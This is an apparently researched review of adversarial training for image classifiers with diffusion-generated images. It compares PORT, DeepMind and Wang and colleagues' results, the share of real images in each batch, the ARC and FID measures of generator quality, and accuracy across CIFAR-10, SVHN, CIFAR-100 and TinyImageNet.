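Robust accuracy changes by only 0.1 points between weights of 0.15 and 0.40, far less than the variation DeepMind measured between repeated runs on CIFAR-10. Above 0.40 it falls steadily, losing 1.3 points by 0.50 and 5.8 by 0.90. Clean accuracy is flat from 0.40 to 0.50 but 4.1 points lower at 0.15. A weight of 0.40 is therefore a good compromise, but for robust accuracy alone the best weight could lie anywhere from 0.15 (or lower) to somewhat above 0.40.

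Gradient noise changes with the mixture, which complicates the comparison a little, but it can't explain the main pattern. The 0.50 setting had the least noise for its mixture, yet it did worse than the 0.15 setting, which had about 50% more.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For their main experiments, the team sampled 15 million DDPM images and kept 10 million, either at random or by a score described below. They pseudo-labeled the images with LaNet, an ordinary classifier that is 99.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for changes of up to 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

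| Network | TRADES, real images only | PORT, 10 million random images | PORT, 10 million selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | 48.7% (82.0%) | 55.6% (84.4%) | 55.7% (84.6%) |
| WRN-34-10 (46 million parameters) | 53.1% (84.9%) | 60.3% (86.7%) | 60.6% (87.0%) |

The WRN-34-10 gained 7.5 points and the ResNet-18 gained 7.0. With generated images, the WRN-34-10 also beat DeepMind's WRN-70-16, which has almost six times as many parameters but was trained on real images alone (57.2%). Against changes whose overall size was limited to 127/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.4%.

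The baselines come from earlier work that used a different loss and half the computation per step, so the generated images may not account for all of the improvement. Extra computation alone would probably not have helped much, because longer training on real images tends to cause robust overfitting. DeepMind also found a similar gain, 6.29 points, over a carefully tuned baseline.

Two earlier sets of results indicate how much these figures vary. *On Improving Adversarial Robustness Using Proxy Distributions* (2021), a workshop paper by the same team, used a pool of 6 million DDPM images and reached 54.3% with the ResNet-18 and 59.5% with the WRN-34-10. An early version of the main paper used the same images, minus about 99,000 doubtful ones, and reported 54.8% and 59.1%, so the ResNet-18 did 0.5 points better and the WRN-34-10 did 0.4 points worse. Going from 6 million images to 10 million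 random ones added 0.8 to 1.3 points, a little more than that variation, while choosing the images by score added 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is less.

### Ranking seven generators

The team chose DDPM after comparing it with six generative adversarial networks. For each of the seven generators, they trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on a million generated images and no real ones, then tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set. ARC is the team's own measure of how far a generator's images are from the real data and, as with FID, lower is better.

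| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

Only DDPM images beat the 48.7% the same network reached with real images. Their 4.4-point lead is close to the 4.0 points DeepMind found with a larger network. PORT's mixture of real and random DDPM images scored 2.5 points higher than DDPM images alone, although part of that gain may come from the mixture's pool being ten times as large.

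StyleGAN had the best FID, yet the classifier trained on its images was 8 points behind the one trained on DDPM images, the same reversal that DeepMind saw. An early version of the paper shows that much less of the robustness learned from StyleGAN images carried over to real ones. The team tested each classifier with a weak four-step PGD attack, first on new images from the generator used to train it and then on real images. The StyleGAN and DDPM classifiers were almost level on generated images, at 78.4% and 79.2%, but fell to 51.8% and 73.6% on real ones.

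FID ranked only one of the seven generators, NDA, correctly. The team also computed FID with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, in case the usual ImageNet features were causing the errors, and DDPM dropped to fourth. Inception score, another common quality measure, ranked StyleGAN first, and the average pixel distance to the nearest real image ranked E2GAN first.

### ARC and the robust discriminator

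ARC uses a discriminator, a network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. An ordinary discriminator is of little use for judging which generator is closest to the real data, because its accuracy is near 100% for all of them. A ResNet-18 identified the images of every generator with at least 98.3% accuracy, and even a network of four small layers reached at least 94.6%.

Sehwag and colleagues made the task harder by letting an attacker alter each image by up to ε before the discriminator classified it. With a large enough ε, an attacker can make real and generated images look alike, and accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing. Writing A(ε) for the best accuracy that any discriminator can keep against such changes, they defined

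$$\text{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \big(A(\epsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,d\epsilon$$

ARC is the area between the discriminator's accuracy curve and the 50% line. If tiny changes confuse the discriminator, the curve drops quickly and ARC is small. To estimate ARC, the team took a million images from each generator and held out 10,000 for testing. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 discriminator for 100 epochs on the remaining 990,000 and the CIFAR-10 images, and combined the results of three runs.

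ARC put all seven generators in the right order, plausibly because it measures differences on the scale that matters to a robust classifier. Suppose a generator leaves a faint pixel pattern, one colour level strong, on otherwise excellent images. An ordinary discriminator can detect the pattern every time, but a change of 1/255 can erase it, so it adds very little to ARC. It should also do little harm in training, because a classifier trained against changes of 8/255 learns to ignore such patterns. Misshapen animals or missing kinds of truck take much larger changes to hide. FID doesn't measure how far the pixels would have to move to remove a difference. The team also proved that ARC gives a lower bound on a distance between the generated and real distributions. That distance limits how much robustness can be lost in moving from generated to real images.

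A perfect ranking of seven items would happen by chance once in 5,040 tries. But DiffCrBigGAN and NDA were only 0.3 points apart in robust accuracy, so repeated training could easily have reversed their order. ARC was also less reliable for training without perturbations, where E2GAN images gave slightly better clean accuracy than WGAN-ALP images.

Labels may account for some of FID's failure. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN are unconditional, so a classifier labelled their images. The other four generators are class-conditional, and each image's label was the class used to generate it. Within each of these two groups, FID misorders only one neighbouring pair. Its large errors are between the groups, where the two BigGAN variants have much better FIDs than WGAN-ALP and E2GAN but gave worse classifiers. If the BigGANs often generated images of the wrong class, robust accuracy would fall and FID would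 not detect the problem. But ARC does not use labels either, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Choosing images and adding more of them

The discriminator can also score single images. The team perturbed each image slightly (0.25/255) to lower the discriminator's estimated probability that it was generated, then used the resulting probability as the score. They treated a low score as a sign that the image was close to real data. They sorted 6 million DDPM images into ten equal groups by score and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the groups with the lowest and highest scores. Keeping the best 10 million of 15 million images helped far less in the main results, presumably because a random 10 million already contains plenty of good images.

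To test the effect of quantity, the team trained a ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images, with no real images in the batches. They used StyleGAN because DDPM was slow, taking 23.8 hours per million images on four GPUs. The published curves show clean and robust accuracy both rising with the number of images, on new StyleGAN images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. An earlier test in the workshop paper covered only cars and trucks, with 1,000 to 2 million generated images and a single-step attack. Clean accuracy on real images passed 90% with 100,000 generated images, but robust accuracy on real images rose much more slowly. None of these runs included real images in training, so they don't show whether the best γ changes as the pool grows.

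### Certified accuracy and other datasets

The same mixture also improved certified robustness, where a proof guarantees that no change within the limit can alter the prediction. The team used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. At a limit of 2/255, a WRN-28-10 trained with generated images reached 65.3% certified accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' version of the method reached 58.6% with CIFAR-10 alone and 63.8% with 500,000 web images.

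Gains on other datasets depended on the generator. On AFHQ, a set of 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, 300,000 StyleGAN images raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 84.3% to 86.5%. In a 2021 version of the paper, the team concluded that generators were not yet good enough to improve robustness on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

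## The 2023 CIFAR-10 recipe with EDM images

By 2023 diffusion models had improved much on DDPM, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether better images would also make classifiers more robust. They started from Rahul Rade's PyTorch version of the DeepMind experiments and changed little besides the images, replacing those from DDPM with images from EDM. They kept the TRADES loss, the weight averaging and the fixed real share α. Their baseline, a WRN-28-10 trained on real images alone, reached 54.37% robust accuracy, close to DeepMind's 54.44%.

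With a million EDM images added, the same network reached 63.35%. DeepMind had reached 60.73% with a million DDPM images and batches of 1,024, twice as large. Wang and colleagues got 63.96% when they also used batches of 1,024 and trained for 800 epochs.

### Generation, labels and the filter

EDM needs only about 20 denoising steps per image, so it generates large pools of images much faster than DDPM. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images in 11 hours, which would have taken about 119 hours at the rate the PORT team reported for DDPM. Both teams used four GPUs, though perhaps not the same GPU model.

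An ordinary WRN-28-10 with 96.15% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was used to select the pool of 1 million images. It scored the 500,000 images generated for each class by classification confidence, and the top 100,000 per class went into the pool. With class-conditional EDM, the classifier no longer supplies the labels, but its scores still determine which images the robust network trains on. This filter can discard malformed animals and images of the wrong class, but it can also discard good images, such as a truck seen from an odd angle.

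Wang and colleagues do not say why they dropped the filter above 1 million images, but a likely reason is the time needed to generate the images. To fill a pool of 50 million with only the top fifth, they would have had to generate 250 million, which would have taken their four processors about 23 days.

### The sweep at 1 million images

To choose α, Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with the filtered pool of 1 million generated images, varying the real share of each batch from 0 (generated images only) to 1 (real images only). Clean and robust accuracy both peaked at α = 0.3, DeepMind's default with DDPM. Training on generated images alone again beat training on real images alone.

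They published the sweep as a plot, but their other experiments give figures for two of its points at the default settings of 400 epochs and batches of 512. At α = 0.3 the network had 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. At α = 1 it had 84.55% and 54.37%, even though they stopped training at its best point to avoid robust overfitting. Training on the mixture gave 9.0 points more robust accuracy than training on real images alone, and the network trained only on generated images falls between the two. DeepMind's corresponding network, trained only on DDPM images, was 2.30 points below the best mixture.

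The optimum of 0.3 is approximate. Wang and colleagues trained one configuration, α = 0.3 with 1 million images, five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points for robust accuracy and 0.15 for clean accuracy. They lacked the resources to repeat the other experiments. With one run per setting, a sweep can easily misplace the peak by one step if neighbouring settings score within a few tenths of a point of each other, as the results for larger pools suggest they do.

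### From 0.3 to 0.2

Wang and colleagues lowered α to 0.2 in their main results for every CIFAR-10 pool larger than 1 million images. They based this on a comparison at 5 million images, training a WRN-28-10 at both values of α with three combinations of batch size and training length.

| Batch size | Epochs | Robust accuracy, α = 0.2 | Robust accuracy, α = 0.3 | Difference | Clean accuracy, α = 0.2 | Clean accuracy, α = 0.3 | Difference |
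|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 400 | 64.25% | 64.05% | +0.20 | 91.15% | 91.07% | +0.08 |
| 1,024 | 800 | 65.53% | 65.40% | +0.13 | 91.87% | 91.72% | +0.15 |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 66.34% | 66.29% | +0.05 | 92.16% | 91.88% | +0.28 |

They describe 0.2 as "consistently" better, and it did have higher robust and clean accuracy in all three pairs, though the middle pair tied at 66.43% under the weaker 40-step PGD attack. But the differences are tiny. Of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the robust classifier at α = 0.2 got 20 more right in the first pair, 13 more in the second and 5 more in the third.

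If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.12 × √2, or about 0.17. Only the first of the three differences is larger than that. Their average is 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.17/√3, or about 0.10. If the two shares were equally good, an average at least this favourable to 0.2 would occur about one time in ten. Counting only which share won each comparison gives a similar figure, since three equally matched pairs would all favour 0.2 one time in eight.

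The clean accuracies add little, because they come from the same six networks. The estimate of 0.12 is rough, since it rests on five runs with a different pool and the shortest training schedule, and longer runs may vary more or less. If the true difference is 0.13 points, the average difference would reach twice its standard error after about seven pairs of runs. Each run in the last row of the table took about 92 hours on four A100 processors, which explains why nobody trained that many.

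In the same paper's test of batch sizes, Wang and colleagues report 65.21% robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 trained with 5 million images and batches of 512. That is about a point higher than either network in the first row, which used the same pool and batch size, and the gap is about five times the effect of changing α. They give 400 epochs as the default for both experiments, so either some other setting differed or the batch-size test ran for longer than stated. Longer training is the likelier explanation, since the scores are close to those of the 800-epoch networks.

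Wang and colleagues reported only two shares at 5 million images, so a share of 0.1 or 0.25 could be better than 0.2. They reported no comparison for 20 million or 50 million images, the pool sizes they used for their best results.

To show that the best share changes as the pool grows, an experiment has to show that 0.3 beats 0.2 with the small pool and that 0.2 beats 0.3 with the large one. The quantity of interest is then the difference between two differences. With one run in each of the four cells, its standard deviation would be about 0.24 points, larger than any of the differences in the table. Even if 0.2 did better with 5 million images, the best share could still be the same for both pools, for example 0.25.

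### Pool size and the filter

Even if the shift from 0.3 to 0.2 is real, the number of images is not the only possible cause, because the filtering changed too. The pool of 1 million contains only the images that were easiest for an ordinary classifier, while the pool of 5 million contains everything the generator produced.

Removing the filter could raise or lower the best real share, α. A filtered pool has less variety, so real images may be needed to supply the unusual cases that the filter threw out. Removing the filter would then lower the best α, which is the direction that Wang and colleagues report, even if the number of images had no effect. But an unfiltered pool contains more malformed and mislabelled images, which should favour a larger real share. DeepMind found that the same kind of filter improved the FID of VDVAE images and worsened that of BigGAN images, so both effects occur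 in practice.

Wang and colleagues could have run the missing experiment without generating new images, by drawing 1 million at random from the 5 million they already had and comparing α = 0.2 with α = 0.3 on that pool. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, did draw their million at random from the same EDM images, both to avoid selection bias from the classifier and to isolate the effect of quantity by using one selection process for every pool size. But they were training classifiers with provable guarantees, a different method, and did not compare the best share across pool sizes.

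Wang and colleagues varied the pool size while holding α at 0.3. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with batches of 512. The middle column gives robust accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and the last column gives it at the end of training.

| Generated pool | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
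| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million (filtered) | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting has nearly disappeared by 500,000 images, and the gains beyond that are small. Going from 500,000 to 1 million adds 0.59 points. From 1 million to 5 million, each doubling of the pool adds about 0.30 points on average, and from 5 million to 50 million each doubling adds about 0.14. The gain per doubling declines with no visible jump where the filter is no longer used, so the filter probably has little net effect on robust accuracy at α = 0.3. It could still affect which share works best, since the loss of variety and the removal of bad images might cancel out at 0.3 but not at 0.2.

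The fixed share is also an odd choice for the smallest pools. With 50,000 generated images and α = 0.3, training uses each generated image 280 times and each real one 120 times. A larger α might have done better there, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. If it had, the gains from adding generated images in the top rows of the table would look smaller.

Changing α affected robust accuracy much less than changing the pool of generated images. With 800 epochs, batches of 1,024 and α = 0.3, switching from 1 million filtered images to 5 million unfiltered ones raised robust accuracy from 63.96% to 65.40%, a gain of 1.44 points. Lowering α to 0.2 then added 0.13 points.

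### The best results

Wang and colleagues obtained their highest accuracies by increasing the pool size, batch size and training time together. The table shows the progression for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Generated pool | Real share (α) | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 0.3 | 512 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
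| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 0.3 | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 0.2 | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 0.2 | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 0.3 | 512 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 0.2 | 512 | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 0.2 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The WRN-28-10 reached 67.31%, 3.93 points above DeepMind's best result for that network, which used 100 million DDPM images. It also beat DeepMind's best WRN-70-16, a network more than seven times as large. The recipe's own WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%, the first robust accuracy above 70% from a network trained without external images. The previous best with external images was 66.58%. Against changes limited by their overall size (128/255), the WRN-28-10 reached 83.63% and the WRN-70-16 84.86%.

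Much of the rise came from longer training. With a pool of 20 million generated images, α = 0.2 and batches of 2,048, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.69% robust accuracy after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800 and 67.14% after 1,600. Longer training helped only when generated images were included. On real images alone, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. Enlarging the pool eventually made little difference. At 1,600 epochs, going from 5 million to 20 million generated images added 0.80 percentage points, and going from 20 million to 50 million added 0.03.

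The 70.69% network held the record only briefly. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, quotes a version of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, that ranks another 2023 network first with 71.07%. That network also used 50 million synthetic images, but with a modified architecture. The 70.69% network is still a common reference point. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses it as the strongest of ten CIFAR-10 models.

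### Image quality at a fixed share

The number of denoising steps controls image quality, so Wang and colleagues could make better and worse pools with the same generator. They generated pools with 5 to 40 steps, from both the class-conditional and the unconditional EDM, and trained a WRN-28-10 on each at their default α of 0.3. The ordinary classifier labeled the images in the unconditional pools. In a separate test, they generated images with an older unconditional diffusion model by Song and colleagues, first with its original sampling method and then with parts of EDM's method added. Every pool had 1 million images.

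| Generator | Steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Class-conditional EDM | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| Unconditional EDM | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Unconditional EDM | 10 | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
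| Unconditional EDM | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| Song and colleagues' model, original sampler | 40 | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| The same, with EDM's solver and time steps | 20 | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| The same, with EDM's full sampler | 20 | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |

Among the unconditional pools, robust accuracy rises every time FID falls, from 57.19% at an FID of 37.78 to 62.45% at 1.96. This relationship is much more consistent than the one DeepMind or the PORT team found across generators of different kinds, perhaps because diffusion models make similar mistakes. Clean accuracy tracks FID less closely. The five-step unconditional images, despite their very poor FID, gave a higher clean accuracy than two of the three pools from Song and colleagues' model.

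Cutting the class-conditional EDM from 20 steps to 5 lowered robust accuracy by 5.57 points. However, Wang and colleagues did not re-tune α, the share of real images, for the poorer images. They kept it at 0.3, which they had found best for good images, so 70% of every batch consisted of images with an FID of about 35. DeepMind's blurry images worked best at α = 0.8 and did harm below 0.5. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found the same tendency when it made diffusion images gradually noisier and the best ratio of synthetic to real images fell, though it measured validation loss rather than robust accuracy.

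The 5.57-point gap therefore overstates the unavoidable loss from poorer images, because it also includes the effect of a share that was probably wrong for them. If 0.3 is the best share for the 20-step images, re-tuning can only help the five-step ones, so the gap between the two pools at their own best shares is at most 5.57 points and may be much smaller.

Even at this share, the five-step images beat real images alone by 3.41 points. DeepMind's VDVAE images had a better FID, 26.44, but added only 1.07 points at their best share. Filtering may explain part of the difference. VDVAE's FID was 36.88 before DeepMind filtered its images. Wang and colleagues probably measured FID before filtering, because their 1.82, computed from 50,000 generated images, is very close to the 1.79 that Altstidl and colleagues cite for EDM. The five-step images that passed the filter may therefore have been much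 better than an FID of 35.54 suggests.

The 57.78% looks slightly too high. In both five-step rows, accuracy is a little higher under AutoAttack than under 40-step PGD (which gives 57.33% for the class-conditional images). AutoAttack is the stronger attack, and in every other row it gives the lower accuracy, usually by a little over a point. The true drop in robust accuracy from using five steps at α = 0.3 could be about a point larger than reported.

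Between 15 and 40 steps, the class-conditional FID varies only from 1.82 to 1.88, and robust accuracy from 63.03% to 63.35%. Robust accuracy would typically vary about as much across six repeated runs of a single setting. But the settings rank almost the same by robust accuracy as by FID, which would rarely happen by chance, so even these small differences in image quality may have a slight effect.

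Class-conditional images had a clearer advantage, which FID does not explain. At 20 steps they gave 0.90 points more robust accuracy than unconditional images. Even the ten-step class-conditional images did better than the 20-step unconditional ones, despite a worse FID (2.48 against 1.96). The labels are a plausible reason. Unconditional images get their labels from a classifier, including its mistakes. A class-conditional generator learned from the true labels of the training set, so it can produce a correctly labelled image that the classifier would have got wrong.

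## SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

On CIFAR-10, DeepMind and Wang's team both used a real share of 0.3 with a pool of 1 million images. On SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, their shares range from 0.2 to 0.4. DeepMind swept the share on each of these three datasets, while Wang's team published a sweep only for CIFAR-10. All results below are for perturbations of up to 8/255. The network is a WRN-28-10 unless a table lists another.

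### SVHN

SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images, all small colour crops of digits from photographed house numbers. There are ten classes, one for each digit. With real images alone, DeepMind's network reached 92.87% clean accuracy but only 56.83% robust accuracy, a wider gap than on CIFAR-10. (The 86.0% that Carmon's team reported in 2019 was for changes half as large.)

Gowal and colleagues trained a new DDPM on the SVHN training set and sampled 1 million images from it. They labelled the images with an ordinary classifier that was 96.54% accurate on the test set. If it was equally accurate on the generated images, about 35,000 of the labels were wrong.

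They then varied α from 0 to 1, as they had on CIFAR-10. The curve has a single labelled peak at 60.90%, 4.07 points above the 56.83% for real images alone. Rebuffi and colleagues describe the trend as similar to CIFAR-10's, where a mixture gave better results than either source alone. The plot's vertical axis starts at about 56%, so training on generated digits alone probably did little or no worse than training on real ones.

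Neither DeepMind paper states in its text which α gave the peak, but Wang and colleagues list it as 0.4 in their comparison table. That is higher than the 0.3 used on CIFAR-10, but SVHN also has more real images to share the extra weight. With 1 million generated images, each real image counts 9.1 times as much as a generated one on SVHN at α = 0.4, and 8.6 times as much on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3. Matching the CIFAR-10 weight on SVHN would require an α of about 0.39. The two values of α may therefore reflect the same best weight for a real image relative to a generated one, although a sweep in steps of about 0.1 is too coarse to establish that.

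| Training images | Real share (α) | Weight of a real image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1 | – | 92.87% | 56.83% |
| Real only, with CutMix | 1 | – | 94.52% | 57.32% |
| Real and 1 million DDPM | 0.4 | 9.1 | 94.15% | 60.90% |
| Real and 1 million DDPM, with CutMix | 0.4 | 9.1 | 94.39% | 61.09% |
| Real and 1 million EDM | 0.2 | 3.4 | 95.19% | 61.85% |
| Real and 50 million EDM | 0.2 | 171 | 95.56% | 64.01% |

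CutMix gained only 0.49 points on SVHN, compared with 3.06 on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that it was not designed for SVHN. Pasting a piece of one digit over another can easily produce something that is neither, so simple alterations of the real images are a poor substitute for new ones on this dataset.

For the EDM rows, Wang and colleagues trained their own class-conditional EDM on the SVHN training set and halved the real share from 0.4 to 0.2. They give this value in their results table without a sweep or an explanation. They probably did some tuning, because they also changed other settings for SVHN, raising the TRADES weight β from 5 to 6 and shortening each PGD step from 2/255 to 1.25/255. Without the accuracies at other shares, we can't tell whether 0.2 was clearly better than 0.4 or about the same.

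The generator improved by the usual measure, FID, which on SVHN was 4.89 for DDPM and 1.39 for EDM. This may be why the best real share fell from 0.4 to 0.2, but the labels changed too. A classifier labelled the DDPM digits, while each EDM digit's label was the class the team had requested. One advantage of real images is that their labels are reliable, so better labels on the generated images would also lower the best real share, even if the pictures were no better. Separating the two explanations would take at least a sweep on EDM digits relabelled by DeepMind's classifier.

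The new generator, EDM, also brought a surprisingly small gain on SVHN. With 1 million images, batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs, it beat DDPM by 0.95 points on SVHN and 3.23 on CIFAR-10, even though FID had fallen much more on SVHN. DeepMind's training length is uncertain here too, since the workshop paper by Gowal and colleagues gives 800 epochs and the October paper gives 400. Perhaps DDPM's digits were already good enough for this purpose, or perhaps a share of 0.2 was too low for SVHN and limited the gain.

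FID may be a poor guide for digits, since it relies on a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. When Wang and colleagues sampled with 5 steps, FID was much higher on SVHN (125.77) than on CIFAR-100 (24.54), but with 25 steps it was lower on SVHN. The only generated images they used for training were the 25-step ones, so there are no results showing how poorer digits would have affected robust accuracy or the best share.

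The last row of the table shows a gain of 2.16 points, but that run used a pool 50 times as large, doubled the batch size and trained for twice as long. The team never filtered the SVHN images and used a share of 0.2 for both pools. This fits the suspicion that the filter, rather than the number of images, contributed to the change from 0.3 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, but a difference between the datasets would explain it just as well.

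### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 500 real images for each of its 100 classes, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. A pool of 1 million generated images adds 10,000 per class. In a batch of 512 with α = 0.3, each class has on average between one and two real images and between three and four generated ones.

Gowal and colleagues again trained a new DDPM and varied the share of real images. Robust accuracy rose from 28.75% with real images alone to 31.23% at the best mixture, a gain of 2.48 points. Neither DeepMind paper states the best α in its text, and Wang's comparison table doesn't list it for this dataset. It may have been their default of 0.3, but Rebuffi and colleagues also don't mention the 0.4 on SVHN, so the default is weak evidence of the best α outside CIFAR-10.

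The choice of attack matters more on this dataset than on CIFAR-10. The 31.23% is from DeepMind's AA+MT sequence, and AutoAttack lowers it to 30.81%. The table therefore gives both figures where available.

| Network | Generated pool | Real share (α) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AA+MT | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 1 | 59.05% | 28.75% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM | not stated | 59.18% | 31.23% | 30.81% |
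| WRN-28-10 | 1 million EDM | 0.3 | 68.06% | – | 35.65% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million EDM | 0.2 | 72.58% | – | 38.83% |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 1 | 59.65% | 30.62% | – |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM | not stated | 60.46% | 33.93% | 33.49% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million EDM | 0.3 | 70.21% | – | 38.69% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million EDM | 0.2 | 75.22% | – | 42.67% |

DDPM images hardly changed the smaller network's clean accuracy, and wrong labels are a likely reason. The classifier that labelled the images was 79.98% accurate on the CIFAR-100 test set. At that rate, about 200,000 of the million labels were wrong, which is four times the number of real training images. Wrong labels should hurt clean accuracy most directly, because the robustness term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels.

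Rebuffi and colleagues also tried CutMix on CIFAR-100. CutMix alone raised the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy to 62.97%, well above the result with DDPM images, and its robust accuracy under AA+MT to 30.50%. Adding CutMix to the DDPM images brought robust accuracy to 32.85%, 1.62 points higher than with DDPM images alone. On CIFAR-10 the same addition did not change this network's robust accuracy, so DDPM images seem to have left more room for improvement on CIFAR-100.

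With 1 million EDM images, the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy was 8.88 points higher than with DDPM images, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.84 points higher, even though Wang and colleagues used smaller batches. Their best network reached 42.67% robust accuracy, beating even the previous record for networks that used outside data, 36.88%. The generator's FID had fallen from 5.58 to 2.09, but the labels had also improved because this EDM was class-conditional. The large rise in clean accuracy suggests that the labels were an important part of the gain.

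The PORT team's result, which Wang and colleagues include in their comparison, fits this explanation. The team trained a WRN-34-10 with generated images from a class-conditional DDPM and reached 65.90% clean accuracy but only 31.20% robust accuracy. The network, loss and length of training all differed from DeepMind's, so the evidence is only suggestive.

For CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues used the same shares of real images as for CIFAR-10, 0.3 with a pool of 1 million generated images and 0.2 with anything larger. They also kept the TRADES weight β at 5, and they report no sweep of either setting on CIFAR-100. They filtered the smaller pool in the same way, but the classifier that scored the images had a test accuracy of only 80.47%, compared with 96.15% on CIFAR-10.

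The best share of real images may well differ between the two datasets. With only 500 photographs per class, the generator has less to learn from, which might make its images worse and favour a larger real share. But repeating those photographs hundreds of times might encourage overfitting, which would favour a smaller one. The untuned choice probably reduced robust accuracy only slightly, judging by the PORT team's search on CIFAR-100, where results barely differed between loss weights of 0.15 and 0.40.

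### TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, with 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 200 classes. Like CIFAR-100, it has 500 real training images per class, but they are 64 by 64 pixels, so each has four times as many colour values as a CIFAR image. Wang and colleagues tried two EDM generators on it, with different shares of real images in the training batches.

The generated images for TinyImageNet came from two EDMs. One was trained on TinyImageNet's own training images. The other was a published EDM trained on all of ImageNet and sampled only for TinyImageNet's 200 classes. Each produced 1 million images, all of which went into the pool with the requested class as the label.

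| Generator | Generator's training data | Real share (α) | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 0.4 | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| DDPM | ImageNet | 0.3 | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM | ImageNet | 0.2 | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The first and third rows are from DeepMind. Gowal and colleagues also used a generator trained on ImageNet, and the best gain they found when varying the share was 5.10 points. They describe the generator as a class-conditional DDPM, except in one footnote where they call it StyleGAN2, probably by mistake. The 0.3 again comes from Wang's comparison table.

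The two EDM rows differ by 7.90 points, although they have the same classifier, pool size, batch size and training length. If the share matters as little here as it did between 0.2 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, most of the difference must come from the images.

The ImageNet generator was better at making images, but it also had more training data. ImageNet has about 1,200 photographs per class, so its 200 relevant classes contain roughly 240,000, more than twice as many as TinyImageNet provides. Its other 800 classes hold nearly a million more, from which a generator can learn how fur, water and metal look even if it never has to generate those classes. Some of the 7.90 points therefore come from outside data that reached the classifier through the generator. Because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, the generator may also have trained on some of TinyImageNet's test images, which would inflate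 the result further.

For the same reason, the two real shares are weak evidence about generator quality. The team chose 0.4 for the generator with the smaller training set and 0.2 for the one with the larger, as expected if better generated images need fewer real ones. However, new information from outside the dataset would also justify a smaller real share, regardless of image quality. The team reports no FID for either generator on this dataset and no runs with the two shares swapped. The results are consistent with the best share falling from 0.4 to 0.2, but they would look much the same if both pools worked best at 0.3 and accuracy varied little with the share.

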